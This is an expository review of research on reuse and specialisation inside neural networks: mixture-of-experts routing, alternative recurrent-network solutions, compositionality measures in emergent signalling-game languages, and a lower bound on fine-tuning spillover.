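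Language can divide experts as well. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared how much routing weight each expert received for Hebrew and for English. In a Qwen base model, 56.2% of experts received measurably more weight for one language than for the other, against about a quarter in a Nemotron model. The threshold was a relative difference of only 0.1, so these experts may still process both languages.

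An expert may also have several unrelated specialities. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde studied this with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a pattern of activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose that expert. They then grouped all these features by meaning into about 50 clusters.

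If each expert had one subject, its 20 features should fall into one cluster. In the deepest layers tested, they fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. Random features would fall into about 16.6, so the experts were somewhat coherent but far from having a single subject. The method assigned each feature to at most one expert, so it could detect several functions within one expert but not one function shared by several experts.

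Lasy and colleagues compare this with superposition. Two topics that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference, just as two rare concepts can share a dimension. If they are right, an expert that handles both anatomy and medieval history might not do any computation common to both subjects. A list of shared experts would then overstate how much the subjects have in common.

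Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked inside the experts to see whether this happens. They scored each unit by the size of its contribution to the layer's output:

importance = √(Σ (p · a)²) · ‖w‖

The sum runs over all tokens in a sample. Here p is the routing weight of the unit's expert, a is the unit's activity, and w is the list of weights through which the unit affects the output. The samples covered chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code.

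In six models, two samples of the same kind of text shared 58 to 74% of their most important units (the top 6.25%), while samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24%. Chance would give about 6%. Units were therefore much more specific to a domain than the lists of experts suggested, although different domains still shared more units than chance would produce. This repeats the pattern in Li and Subramani's circuits, where large components overlapped far more than the units inside them.

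The specialised units were spread unevenly across mixed experts rather than filling whole ones. On average, 13 to 23% of a model's experts had an unusually high share of the units selected for a given domain alone, and these experts held 66 to 83% of such units. The share of tokens routed to these experts was also 4 to 26 percentage points higher for that domain than for other domains. This could explain why some researchers find experts associated with particular subjects while others find no clear boundaries.

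The format of the text mattered too. For the same kind of content, the units important for multiple-choice questions overlapped by only 35% with those important for longer generated text, compared with 67% between two multiple-choice samples. Every MMLU question in the standing-committee study had the same format, so some of the agreement between subjects may come from the format rather than from a core that the model uses for everything.

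### Training experts to diverge

The evidence so far comes from models whose developers mostly left specialisation to chance. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models*, rewarded it directly. They begin by dividing the variety in a router's choices into two parts:

D_total = D_between + D_within

D_between measures how much the average routing differs between subjects, and D_within measures how much routing varies among tokens on the same subject. In the example with four experts, total variety is two bits whether the subjects have separate experts or each spread evenly over all four. Separate experts put one bit between subjects and one within them, while even spreading puts both within subjects.

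Their extra loss increases the differences in routing between subjects. It averages the routing probabilities for each subject in a batch and penalises every pair of subjects whose averages are close. The team trained models with up to 15 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese and mathematical text. One version used those three categories as its subjects, and another used 49 finer topics.

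The largest model's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 35.59 to 36.34 with three categories and to 36.65 with 49 topics. The smallest model's score rose with the 49 topics but fell slightly with the three categories. The improvements are small, but they show that stronger separation doesn't have to make a model worse.

To test whether the experts had become less interchangeable, Li and colleagues shuffled the router's weights in one layer so that tokens went to the wrong experts. Perplexity generally rose more in the models trained for divergence, particularly in a few layers where experts already mattered most. The test does not rule out shared computations between experts for different subjects. Experts for English and for mathematics could both contain the same piece of grammar and still fail when swapped, because each also performs other computations specific to its subject.

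*EMO* produces separation without subject labels. It relies on the assumption that a document usually keeps to one subject, so it routes all of a document's tokens to experts from the same limited pool. The router selects the pool by averaging its probabilities over the whole document. Different documents can have different pools, and pool size varies at random during training.

Keeping each document to a few experts conflicts with balancing the load over a few documents at a time, which pushes each document's tokens towards as many experts as possible. Training was unstable until the load was balanced over a much larger set of documents. Each document could then keep to a few experts while the whole set used all of them.

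The team trained EMO and a standard model, each with 128 experts per layer, on a trillion tokens. They then deleted all but the experts most relevant to a subject. With a quarter of the experts left, accuracy on MMLU and a harder version of it fell by about one percentage point in EMO and by more than ten in the standard model. With an eighth left, it fell by about three points in EMO and about 15 in the standard model.

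The standard model's experts mostly specialized in surface features such as prepositions and definite articles, while EMO's specialized in subjects such as health or politics. The standard model also appears to have balanced its load over the larger set of documents. If so, removing the pressure against subject specialists was not enough to produce them, and the shared pool explains the difference between the two models.

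Wang, Bhagia and Min describe the complete models as equally good. EMO scored slightly higher on MMLU (42.8 against 42.4) but lower on the other four measures, including a school mathematics test (12.0 against 13.9). Separation may therefore have slightly reduced performance here.

The deletion test is stronger evidence of separation than a difference in routing, because it shows that the model can handle a subject without most of the experts. It doesn't rule out sharing, because every token in EMO passes through the same attention layers and one always-active expert, which could do the work that subjects have in common. Different pools of experts might also contain separate copies of the same operation, as in the networks that learned addition twice.

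### Penalising similarity to an earlier solution

Labels and routing affect a network's activity indirectly. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) put a penalty on the activity itself to find out whether networks could solve familiar memory tasks without the attractors that training almost always produces.

They trained one recurrent network normally, then trained a second on the same task with the objective

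L′ = L + λ S(R₂, R₁)

L is the ordinary error, R₁ and R₂ are the activity of the first and second networks on the same inputs, S measures their similarity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A third network was penalized for resembling either of the first two. The penalty excluded the directions of activity that drive the output, because two networks that both give the right answers must be similar in those directions.

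The choice of S is harder than it looks. Suppose the first network solves the task with a signal x, and the second copies it exactly but adds a second signal, ten times as strong, that has nothing to do with the task. The second network's activity is then

(x, 10z)

where x and z vary equally and are uncorrelated. If S measures how well x predicts the second network's activity, it can account for only 1 part in 101 of the variance, or about 1%. CKA, the popular index from the first section, also falls to about 0.01. By either measure the two networks look almost unrelated, although the second has kept the whole of the old solution.

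Predicting in the other direction closes this loophole. The second network's activity predicts x perfectly, since a readout can pick out the copy and ignore the rest. Qian and Pehlevan show that the same holds for larger networks: irrelevant activity can push CKA and the score for predicting the second network from the first arbitrarily close to zero, but the score for predicting the first from the second stays at 1. They therefore penalized how well the new network predicts the old one.

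The same trick would defeat a simple penalty on similarity between categories within one network. In the 16-object example, the shared "blue" detector gives a blue square and a blue circle a cosine of 0.5. If every object also has a private unit with a strength of 10, the cosine falls to 1/102. The "blue" detector still responds equally to both objects, so a low similarity score is weak evidence that a network has stopped sharing components.

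With the loophole closed, the penalised networks found new solutions. For each of three tasks, Qian and Pehlevan compared them with 40 ordinary networks trained from different random starts and with four scales of starting weights. The first task was to add up one of two noisy signals and ignore the other. Ordinary networks stored the running total on a line of fixed points, with a separate line for each signal. The penalised networks oscillated instead, and the shape of the oscillation depended on which signal they had to add up.

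The second task was to remember three yes-or-no values. Ordinary networks had eight stable fixed points, arranged like the corners of a cube. The first penalised network had none that held the required outputs steady. The second had a fixed point at each corner, but all of them were unstable. Both penalised networks still tracked the values, with small visible errors.

In the third task, remembering an angle, ordinary networks used the ring attractor that Driscoll and colleagues had found. The first penalised network had no ring attractor. Its activity rotated while it was remembering the angle, and the direction that encoded the angle rotated with it.

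These solutions usually performed worse than the ordinary ones under training conditions, but some did better in difficult conditions. The second penalised network was moderately more accurate on the first two tasks when noise was high. On the angle task, the first penalised network did better than ordinary networks when noise was high and the memory period was long, but worse when the memory period was short. The second never did better than ordinary networks on that task and seems simply to have learned it less well.

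The tasks therefore do not require fixed attractors. This supports Turner and Barak's view that such attractors reflect a bias of training, and shows that changing the starting weights was not enough to overcome that bias on these tasks.

Each of these networks learned only one task, however, and the penalty compared it with another network. The experiment therefore can't show whether two tasks inside one network would stop sharing an attractor under a similar penalty. Turner and Barak's orthogonal setting comes closer to testing this, since each task formed its own attractor when the inactive task's output had to stay at zero. Qian and Pehlevan suggest repeating their experiment on networks that learn many tasks, where the extra demands might make alternatives to the usual solution harder to find.

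## Do invented languages reuse parts when the only aim is to tell objects apart?

When two networks invent a language, reuse can appear in their messages as well as in their weights and activity. A message can combine reusable parts, such as one for "blue" and one for "square", or it can be an arbitrary name for the object. In most experiments the result is somewhere in between. The networks succeed at the task and often handle new objects, but their messages seldom break down into one part per property unless the researchers add another demand.

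### The signalling game

In a signalling game, a sender network takes an object as input and produces a message, a short string of symbols with no initial meaning. A receiver network gets the message but not the object. In the reconstruction version, the receiver must use the message to predict all the object's properties, while in the referential version it must pick the object from among distractors.

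Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, used the reconstruction version. Training minimises

L = −(1/n) Σₖ log p(vₖ | m)

where n is the number of properties, vₖ is the correct value of property k, and p is the probability that the receiver gives that value after reading message m. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*, used a line-up, with a reward of 1 for picking the right object and 0 otherwise. Both groups also encouraged the sender to try varied messages, but neither rewarded it for building them in any particular way.

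Suppose there are four objects and four letters. Here are four possible codes:

| Object | Fixed order | Free order | Scrambled | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue box | ac | ac | bc | aa |
| Red box | bc | cb | ac | bb |
| Blue circle | ad | da | ad | cc |
| Red circle | bd | bd | bd | dd |

In the first two codes, a means blue, b means red, c means box and d means circle. The scrambled code is the first code with the messages for the two boxes swapped, so its second letter still gives the shape but its first no longer gives the colour. The last code gives each object an arbitrary name. Every code gives each object its own message, so a receiver that has learned the code can always identify the object.

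There are also far more arbitrary codes than codes that reuse parts. For the 16 coloured shapes in the first section, a formula from Ren and colleagues gives about 21 trillion ways to assign each its own two-letter name from a four-letter alphabet. Only 1,152 of these use one position for colour and the other for shape.

Kuciński, Kołodziej and colleagues (2021) express a further difficulty as a theorem in *Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases*. The first letter of the scrambled code does track an odd property, since it is b for blue boxes and red circles and a for the other two objects. If all four objects are equally common, their frequencies don't make colour a more natural property than this one. A preference for colour has to come from the form of the data, the networks or the training method.

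### Why the usual measure can miss reuse

The standard measure of structure in these languages is topographic similarity, the correlation between how far apart meanings are and how far apart their messages are:

topographic similarity = corr(d(xᵢ, xⱼ), d(mᵢ, mⱼ))

Researchers correlate the distance between two objects with the distance between their messages, across all pairs of objects. The distance between objects is usually the number of properties that differ, and the distance between messages is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The correlation is normally Spearman's, which compares ranks.

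The four objects form six pairs. Taking the blue box with each of the others, then the red box with each circle, and finally the two circles, the distances are:

- Objects: 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1
- Fixed order: 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1
- Scrambled: 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 1
- Free order: 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2
- Names: 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2

The fixed-order code scores 1 and the scrambled code scores −0.5. (Ren and colleagues list an equivalent code at 0.5, without the minus sign.) The other two codes have no score, because a correlation needs some variation. Topographic similarity therefore can't distinguish a list of arbitrary names from a code that uses each letter consistently for one property.

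Chaabouni and colleagues introduced two more specific measures. Positional disentanglement asks whether each position in the message is about a single property:

posdis = average over positions of [I(s; a₁) − I(s; a₂)] / H(s)

Here s is the symbol in a position, H(s) measures how much it varies, and I measures how much it reveals about a property. The properties a₁ and a₂ are the two it reveals most about. Bag-of-symbols disentanglement makes the same comparison using the number of times each symbol occurs, wherever it stands. The four codes score as follows:

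| Measure | Fixed order | Free order | Scrambled | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topographic similarity | 1 | None | −0.5 | None |
| Positional disentanglement | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The last measure works here because every part is one letter long. It fails when parts are longer, as Gilberti, Storks and Dai (2025) found in *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* by testing fully systematic codes they wrote themselves. Three of these codes, in which every value of every property had its own string of characters, scored about 0.08 for bag-of-symbols disentanglement and only about 0.62 for topographic similarity. Topographic similarity was 0.45 for a code with parts of varying length and 0.24 for one with a part for each combination of certain values.

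A low score is therefore weak evidence against reuse. The measure is still widely used, and *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) relies on it to judge when a language should contain detectable patterns.

### New objects without tidy messages

Chaabouni and colleagues tested whether reusable parts appear when networks have to describe combinations they have never seen. The objects had two to four properties, each with 4 to 100 possible values. The researchers trained pairs of networks on 90% of the combinations and tested them on the rest. For example, a pair might see blue triangles and red circles in training, but see blue circles only in the test.

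The networks needed to see each value alongside many others to get new combinations right. With two properties of ten values each, they got none of the new combinations right. With 100 values each, they got about 93% right in one experiment. To separate variety from the amount of data, the researchers kept the number of objects at 10,000 and drew them from larger sets of possible combinations. Accuracy fell to 67% with 140 values per property and 23% with 200.

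But success on new combinations did not depend on tidy messages. When the researchers compared runs that differed only in their random start, at least one of the three measures correlated significantly with accuracy in only 4 of 141 settings. That count is limited evidence, because most settings had ten runs or fewer and only a very strong correlation would have reached significance. The wide variation among successful languages is stronger evidence. In one setting, languages with more than 98% accuracy on new combinations had topographic similarities from 0.11 to 0.64 and positional scores from 0.02 to 0.72.

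The relationship was stronger in the other direction. Of the languages with a positional score above 0.5, 90% had more than 80% accuracy on new combinations, compared with only 11% of those with topographic similarity above 0.5.

Two languages from the setting with 100 values per property illustrate what the scores mean. Both used three symbols per message and worked for more than 99% of new combinations. The researchers shuffled two of the three symbols across messages and checked what the receiver could still identify from the third.

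In the tidier language, the last symbol alone identified the first property 89% of the time, and the middle symbol alone identified the second property 68% of the time. The first symbol was almost useless by itself, but combining it with either of the others raised accuracy on that other symbol's property to 100%. In the other language, no single symbol identified either property more than 8% of the time, so the receiver could interpret a symbol only in the context of the others.

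Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, reached a similar conclusion using languages they chose themselves. Depending on the task, networks could learn a language without reusable parts as fast as one with them, and could generalise as well or better.

Limiting the number of possible messages did not force the networks to reuse parts either. Two symbols from an alphabet of 100 are enough to name 10,000 objects if each symbol gives one property, but no run in that setting learned the task. Across the larger sets of objects, successful training needed at least 5.9 times as many possible messages as objects, on average. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) reviews earlier work that found a middle range for compositional codes. A channel that was too narrow prevented them, and networks with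 too much capacity could memorise the objects instead.

Without a penalty on length, the networks use far more symbols than they need. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues trained networks to name 1,000 inputs, some far more common than others. The networks had 40 different symbols available and could use up to 30 per message. Their messages averaged 29.4 symbols, including the end marker, while the most efficient code would have averaged 2.29. The most common inputs got the longest messages, the opposite of the pattern in human languages.

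A small penalty on length cut the average message length to 7.22 and gave frequent inputs shorter messages. The inputs shared no properties, so the experiment does not test reuse. It does show that networks do not develop a form of efficiency that matters to human speakers if the training objective ignores it, and using a compact set of reusable parts is the same kind of efficiency.

### What makes reusable parts more common

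Replacing the learners had the largest effect on topographic similarity in these experiments. In iterated learning, each generation of networks learns the language from the messages of the last. Ren and colleagues used 64 objects with two properties of eight values each, and every generation went through four steps:

1. A new sender trains briefly on pairs of objects and messages from the previous sender.
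2. A new receiver learns to understand this sender.
3. The two play the game together, which weeds out ambiguous messages.
4. The sender produces messages for the next generation to learn from.

The first step, in which new senders learn the old language, has to be brief, but not too brief. Average topographic similarity over the last ten of 80 generations was 0.94 with 2,000 rounds of this step. It was 0.20 with 100 rounds, because new senders learned too little of the language, and 0.84 with 8,000, because they copied it too faithfully.

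Ren and colleagues explain the effect by learning speed. In a separate test, a new sender learned a structured language faster than a scrambled one. While it was learning an unstructured language, its messages were temporarily more structured than the examples. Keeping training brief preserves the added structure for the next generation. In the neural race, too, whatever serves many cases is learned first. But these experiments measured messages and didn't look for shared weights.

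Replacing both networks each generation also improved performance on unfamiliar objects. With eight objects left out of training, pairs that were never replaced got 13.6% of them right, compared with 59.8% when only the sender was replaced each generation and 84.7% when both networks were. All these systems were almost perfect on the training objects.

Ren's group found a correlation of 0.93 across their settings between topographic similarity and accuracy on the objects left out, which seems to contradict Chaabouni's result. But Ren's group varied the amount of training at each generation, which could affect both quantities, while Chaabouni's group compared runs within one setting. Ren's group also used 64 objects, fewer than the 100 on which Chaabouni's networks failed completely. Perhaps structured messages matter most for new objects when there are too few combinations for networks to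 find another solution through ordinary training.

Chaabouni and colleagues also found that structure makes a language easier for new receivers to learn. They froze senders from the 100-value setting and trained new receivers to understand them. The correlation between topographic similarity and learning speed was 0.87 when the new receivers had the same design as the original ones, and 0.35 when they had a different design without recurrence.

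Replacing learners over generations doesn't always produce a language that reuses parts. *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (2019) found compositional codes for only some ways of presenting the input, though with one run per condition. In *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space*, De Ponte, Gaines-White and colleagues (2026) made some meanings more common than others. Very common meanings could then be expressed in ways that broke the language's usual grammar, much like irregular verbs. When the researchers instead varied how common the individual parts of meanings were, the language failed to pass from one generation to the next, even though learners reliably learned the most common parts.

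Changing what the messages have to describe can also help. *Emergent Communication of Generalizations* (Mu and Goodman, 2021) compared three games with pictures of coloured shapes. In the first, the message had to identify one object. In the second, it had to identify a set of objects that fitted a concept, such as "red triangle" or "blue or rectangle". In the third, the sender and receiver saw different examples of the concept.

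| Game | Accuracy on new concepts | Variation in messages for one concept | Match between messages and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 98% | 7.3 | 0.04 |
| Set, same examples | 87% | 3.9 | 0.59 |
| Set, different examples | 75% | 2.4 | 0.66 |

The third column gives message entropy, and the last column runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for a perfect match. Senders in the one-object game used many different messages for red triangles, presumably because incidental features of each picture were enough to identify it. Senders can't rely on those features when they describe a set.

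These two measures show consistency, not reuse of parts. For a fairer comparison, Mu and Goodman had all the networks describe single objects. Topographic similarity was 0.00 for networks trained on single objects, 0.42 for those trained on sets and 0.63 for those trained with different examples. Networks trained on single objects also did little better than guessing at describing sets.

Mu and Goodman then tested for reuse more directly by training additional networks to combine messages, such as those for "red" and "triangle", into a message for "red and triangle". They had these networks build messages for concepts the networks had not been trained on, then gave the results to the original receiver. In the game with different examples, the receiver was right 70% of the time, compared with 84% for the sender's own messages and 56% for messages borrowed from the most similar concept. The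 languages therefore had some reusable structure, but it could be hard to recognise. For example, one sender's message for green triangles used symbols from "green" and none from "triangle".

Noise can favour reusable parts too, and the four-object codes show why. Suppose a faulty channel swaps a with b, and c with d, each with probability ε, and that the receiver loses one point for each wrong property. In the fixed-order code, each swap spoils one property, so the expected loss is 2ε. In the scrambled code, swapping only the first letter spoils one property, swapping only the second spoils both, and swapping both letters spoils one. The expected loss is

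ε(1 − ε) + 2ε(1 − ε) + ε² = 3ε − 2ε²

With ε = 0.1, the losses are 0.20 and 0.28. This difference depends on partial credit. Both codes deliver a perfect answer with probability (1 − ε)², so an all-or-nothing reward would give neither an advantage.

Kuciński and colleagues prove a general version. If there are as many positions as properties and as many symbols as values, the unambiguous codes with the lowest expected loss are exactly those that give each property its own position. With five symbols, this holds for any noise level below 80%. Their experiments used pictures instead of ready-made lists of properties, with 100 random starts for each condition. Only some noise levels helped in these experiments, and which ones depended on the network and the data.

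Noise can have the opposite effect if the networks have another way to deal with it. The 2026 review of emergent languages describes an experiment in which receivers could signal that they had not understood. This improved performance on new objects but made the messages less compositional.

### What the parts look like

If topographic similarity can miss reuse, another approach is to search the messages for the parts themselves. Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language*, do this with an algorithm called CSAR, for "count, select, ablate, repeat". It looks for morphemes, the smallest pieces of a message that have their own meaning:

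1. Count how often each string of symbols occurs in messages about each property or set of properties.
2. Select the string and meaning that are most informative about each other.
3. Remove this pair from the data wherever the two occur together.
4. Repeat with what is left.

Boldt and Mortensen applied CSAR to two games with simple lists of properties and to Mu and Goodman's three games:

| Game | Parts found | Symbols per part | Properties per part | Topographic similarity |
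|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four properties with four values | 223 | 3.07 | 1.37 | 0.35 |
| Eight yes-or-no properties | 156 | 2.08 | 1.55 | 0.39 |
| One object | 1,124 | 1.76 | 1.01 | 0.04 |
| Set, same examples | 396 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.15 |
| Set, different examples | 351 | 1.89 | 1.43 | 0.17 |

Many parts were more than one symbol long, so treating each symbol as a word would miss them. On average, a part's meaning was close to a single property, which suggests some reuse. But topographic similarity was lowest, at 0.04, in the language whose parts came closest to meaning one property each. Boldt and Mortensen see no obvious relationship between the two measures, though five languages are too few to be sure.

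The one-object language also needed 1,124 parts to describe 11 colours and shapes. It had many forms for the same meaning, which the objective does not penalise. It less often used one form for several meanings, which would confuse the receiver. Such a language does reuse parts, but each part appears in only some of the messages about a property.

CSAR recovered parts better than the alternatives in artificial languages whose parts were already known. Invented languages have no known correct parts to check against, and the algorithm never revises an early choice, so some of the parts it finds may be spurious.

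Gilberti and colleagues made multi-character parts almost unavoidable by using an alphabet of only eight characters. Messages could be up to nine characters long. In one game, the object had three properties, with 42, two and three possible values, modelled on a verb's root, tense and person. They split the messages into segments with byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges characters that often occur together. Messages contained 3.3 segments on average, and a nine-character message with that many segments would have a little under three characters per segment.

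In every version of the game, these segments tracked individual properties better than single characters did. The researchers then penalised pairs of neighbouring characters that were both even-numbered or both odd-numbered, to roughly imitate sounds that are hard to pronounce together. The average fell to 2.3 segments per message, so the segments were longer. This may mean the networks kept the characters of each part together more often. But Gilberti's group acknowledge that the alternating pattern could simply have made the messages easier to compress.

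Some parts expressed two properties at once, as the Spanish ending "-amos" expresses person, number and tense. In six of eight languages, the two properties with the fewest values were the most likely to fuse. Fusing them adds few parts, since two tenses and three persons need six fused parts instead of five separate ones. Fusing tense with the root would require 84 parts instead of 44. Topographic similarity in these languages averaged 0.25, and all but one scored below comparable sets of Spanish and Arabic verbs.

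Fusion also made the codes that Gilberti's group wrote themselves slower to learn. A new receiver needed about five passes through the data to learn a code with separate parts, 29 for the fused code and more than 100 for a random one.

### Reuse inside the sender and receiver

Messages can be a poor guide to the networks that produce them. In Chaabouni's 2020 experiments, the sender received each object as a list with one entry switched on per property, and a linear layer turned the list into its initial activity. For a blue square, that activity is

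h = w_blue + w_square + b

where b is the same for all objects. Every blue object uses the weights w_blue, so the sender shares a component from the start, by design. The receiver's last layer likewise has one set of weights for "blue". The message in between could still be so entangled that no symbol means "blue". In the 2019 experiments, by contrast, each input had an entry of its own, so the first layer had no such weights to share.

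Accuracy on new combinations gives indirect evidence about the networks' hidden layers. A receiver that correctly decodes more than 99% of new combinations can't have memorised each message separately, so it must apply some regular procedure, even when the messages look irregular. Its accuracy doesn't show whether that procedure uses one component for each value or many overlapping ones.

Conversely, a code can have parts that the receiver doesn't use. A receiver with a separate memory for each message would do as well with the fixed-order code as with arbitrary names. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) argues that receivers in conventional signalling models, which are much simpler than neural networks, treat each message as a whole, even if an observer can see parts in it. The paper constructs other models in which receivers do learn what the parts mean.

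Some evidence suggests that the language adapts to the receiver network's internal activity. In the 2019 experiments, untrained senders had no preference for long messages, but trained senders produced them. The internal activity of untrained receivers differed more between these long messages than between the messages of more efficient codes, which should make the long messages easier to tell apart.

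A direct test for shared components would remove one from the sender or receiver and check whether performance drops on all blue objects. Chaabouni's shuffling, Mu and Goodman's combining networks and CSAR all work on messages, so they can't test this. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) develops measures of information for discrete symbols and continuous values, which could put messages and internal activity on a common scale. That would still not show which components the networks rely on.

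Recent experiments with large language models more clearly separate reuse in the messages from reuse inside the network. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), the models have frozen weights and develop a code only by reasoning about the earlier rounds in their memory. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) also keeps the weights fixed and changes the prompts instead. Any reusable parts in these messages can't come from newly shared weights, although the models may draw on components built during their original training.

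## Why can a small change to a trained network alter unrelated outputs?

When fine-tuning adjusts a shared weight to change one output, changes to other weights could cancel the effect on unrelated outputs. Gradient descent makes these compensating changes only if the training data or the objective rewards them.

### An example with three features

Suppose a network has computed three features of an object, "blue", "square" and "circle", and its output is a weighted sum of them:

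f = w·h

A blue square has the features h = (1, 1, 0) and a blue circle has (1, 0, 1). A developer wants to raise the output for the blue square by 1 without changing anything else.

The smallest weight change that does this is (0.5, 0.5, 0), with length 0.71. It also raises the output for the blue circle by 0.5, because both objects use the "blue" weight.

Gradient descent finds exactly this change. If the objective is half the squared error, each step adds a multiple of the blue square's own features to the weights:

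Δw = η · (remaining error) · (1, 1, 0)

Here η is the step size. The "blue" and "square" weights grow by equal amounts, and the "circle" weight doesn't change. Training ends when the two increases add up to 1.

Adding (1/3, 2/3, −1/3) to the weights raises the blue square's output by 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 and leaves the blue circle's output unchanged, since 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. This is the shortest change that does both. Its length is 0.82, about 15% more than the smallest change that raises the blue square's output by 1. Training on the blue square alone can't produce it, because the change lowers the "circle" weight, which the blue square doesn't use. Gradient descent finds it if the developer adds the blue circle to the training data with its old output as the target.

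Protecting one output may still change another. A circle that isn't blue has the features (0, 0, 1). The smallest change doesn't affect its output, but the change that protects the blue circle lowers the non-blue circle's output by 1/3.

Penalising large weight changes doesn't solve the problem either. If the objective includes a penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of the change, training changes the weights by (1, 1, 0)/(2 + λ). With λ = 0.5, the output for the blue square rises by 0.8 and the output for the blue circle by 0.4. The penalty shrinks the intended change and the side effect by the same proportion, so the blue circle's output still moves half as far as the blue square's.

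### Overlapping gradients

In a deeper network, the features change along with the weights, but the linear approximation from the discussion of lazy training still describes small changes. The gradient ∇f(x), which lists how much each weight affects the output for input x, takes the place of h. One step of gradient descent on input x₁ changes the output for another input x₂ by approximately

−η · e₁ · (∇f(x₁) · ∇f(x₂))

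where e₁ is the output for x₁ minus its target. The last factor is the overlap between the two gradients, known as the neural tangent kernel. If it is zero, x₂'s output stays where it is. If it is negative, the two outputs move in opposite directions.

This is the link between sharing and spread. For a single table of weights, the overlap is a product of two terms:

(a₁ · a₂)(δ₁ · δ₂)

Here a is the activity entering the table, and δ measures how much the output depends on each unit that the table feeds. (*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas et al., 2026) uses this product structure to store gradients compactly.) The overlap is therefore zero unless the two inputs produce similar activity and their outputs depend on those units in similar ways. Two tasks with separate outputs don't overlap in their output weights, but they can overlap in every layer below.

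Superposition can also make gradients overlap. When a network arranges five concepts as a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.31. If training raises a linear readout's output for one concept by 1, its output for each neighbour rises by 0.31, even if the concepts are unrelated.

Language models produce a score for every token in their vocabulary and turn the scores into probabilities. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyse how training on one example changes these probabilities for others. In the form given in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), one step on input x₁ with the correct answer y₁ gives

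Δ log π(y | x₂) ≈ −η · A(x₂) · K(x₂, x₁) · G(x₁, y₁)

where π(y | x₂) is the probability of answer y to input x₂. G measures how far the scores for x₁ are from producing the right answer. K contains the gradient overlaps between all the scores for x₁ and all the scores for x₂. A converts changes in scores into changes in log probabilities. Because probabilities must add up to 1, a token can become less likely even if its own score doesn't change. The neglected terms shrink with the square of the step size.

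### A lower bound on spillover

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove that when the overlap is large enough, fitting a few examples must change other outputs. They measure the change on an evaluation distribution, a set of inputs whose outputs fine-tuning was not meant to affect. Spillover loss is half the average squared change on those inputs:

Spill = ½ · average of ‖f_new(x) − f_old(x)‖²

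The gradients of the fine-tuning examples, and all weighted sums of them, form the fine-tuning tangent space. In the three-feature example, this is the line through (1, 1, 0). Tangent-space overlap, γ, measures how strongly movement within this space affects the evaluation inputs. For a network with one output, its square is

γ² = smallest value of [average of (∇f(x) · v)²] / ‖v‖²

over all directions v in the fine-tuning tangent space. The average runs over the evaluation inputs. If even the least disruptive direction changes the evaluation outputs, γ is above zero.

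With the paper's output-scaling factor set to 1, the theorem states that

Spill ≥ c · (γ · ‖r₀‖ / σ_max)²

Here r₀ is the vector of errors on the fine-tuning examples before fine-tuning, σ_max is the most that a weight change of length 1 can move the outputs for those examples, and c is a constant. In the three-feature example, with the blue circle as the only evaluation input, γ² = 1/2, ‖r₀‖ = 1 and σ_max = √2. The squared term is 1/4 and the spillover is ½ × 0.5² = 1/8, so the bound holds with equality when c = 1/2.

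The proof has four steps:

1. Fitting the examples requires some movement. The outputs have to change by r₀, and the weights can't achieve this without moving at least ‖r₀‖/(2σ_max).
2. Nearly all the movement stays in the tangent space, because each step of gradient descent is a weighted sum of the examples' gradients. These gradients turn slightly as the weights move, but the resulting movement outside the original space is at most proportional to ‖r₀‖², which is negligible when the starting errors are small.
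3. By the definition of γ, movement within the space must change the evaluation outputs.
4. The error of the linear approximation is too small to cancel this change. Its average square grows at most with the fourth power of the distance moved, while the squared change grows with the second power.

The proof requires gradients that change smoothly, fine-tuning examples with independent gradients, and starting errors small enough to keep the weights close to where they began. Earlier work on lazy training used this closeness to prove that networks can fit their training data. Awasthi and colleagues use it to prove that outputs elsewhere must change. Because the theorem already assumes small weight changes, keeping them small does not prevent this.

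### Testing the bound in small networks

Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on a linear model, a two-layer ReLU network and a small network with one attention layer. Each input was a sequence of five vectors with 80 numbers each. The inputs came from two populations, A and B, and each population's vectors lay close to a six-dimensional subspace. The researchers varied how many of the six directions the populations shared, from none to all.

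They first trained each model on 5,000 inputs from both populations. They then fine-tuned it on a few inputs from A with shifted labels and measured how much its outputs changed on 1,000 inputs from B. With 32 fine-tuning examples, the average spillover over 40 trials was:

| Model | No common directions | All directions in common |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0026 | 0.1555 |
| Attention | 0.0062 | 0.1493 |

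Spillover increased about 60-fold in the linear model and 24-fold in the attention model. The tangent-space overlap, which the researchers computed from the gradients before fine-tuning, rose with the number of shared directions. The two-layer network behaved similarly. The researchers trained the models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient, so the pattern was not limited to the plain gradient descent in the theorem.

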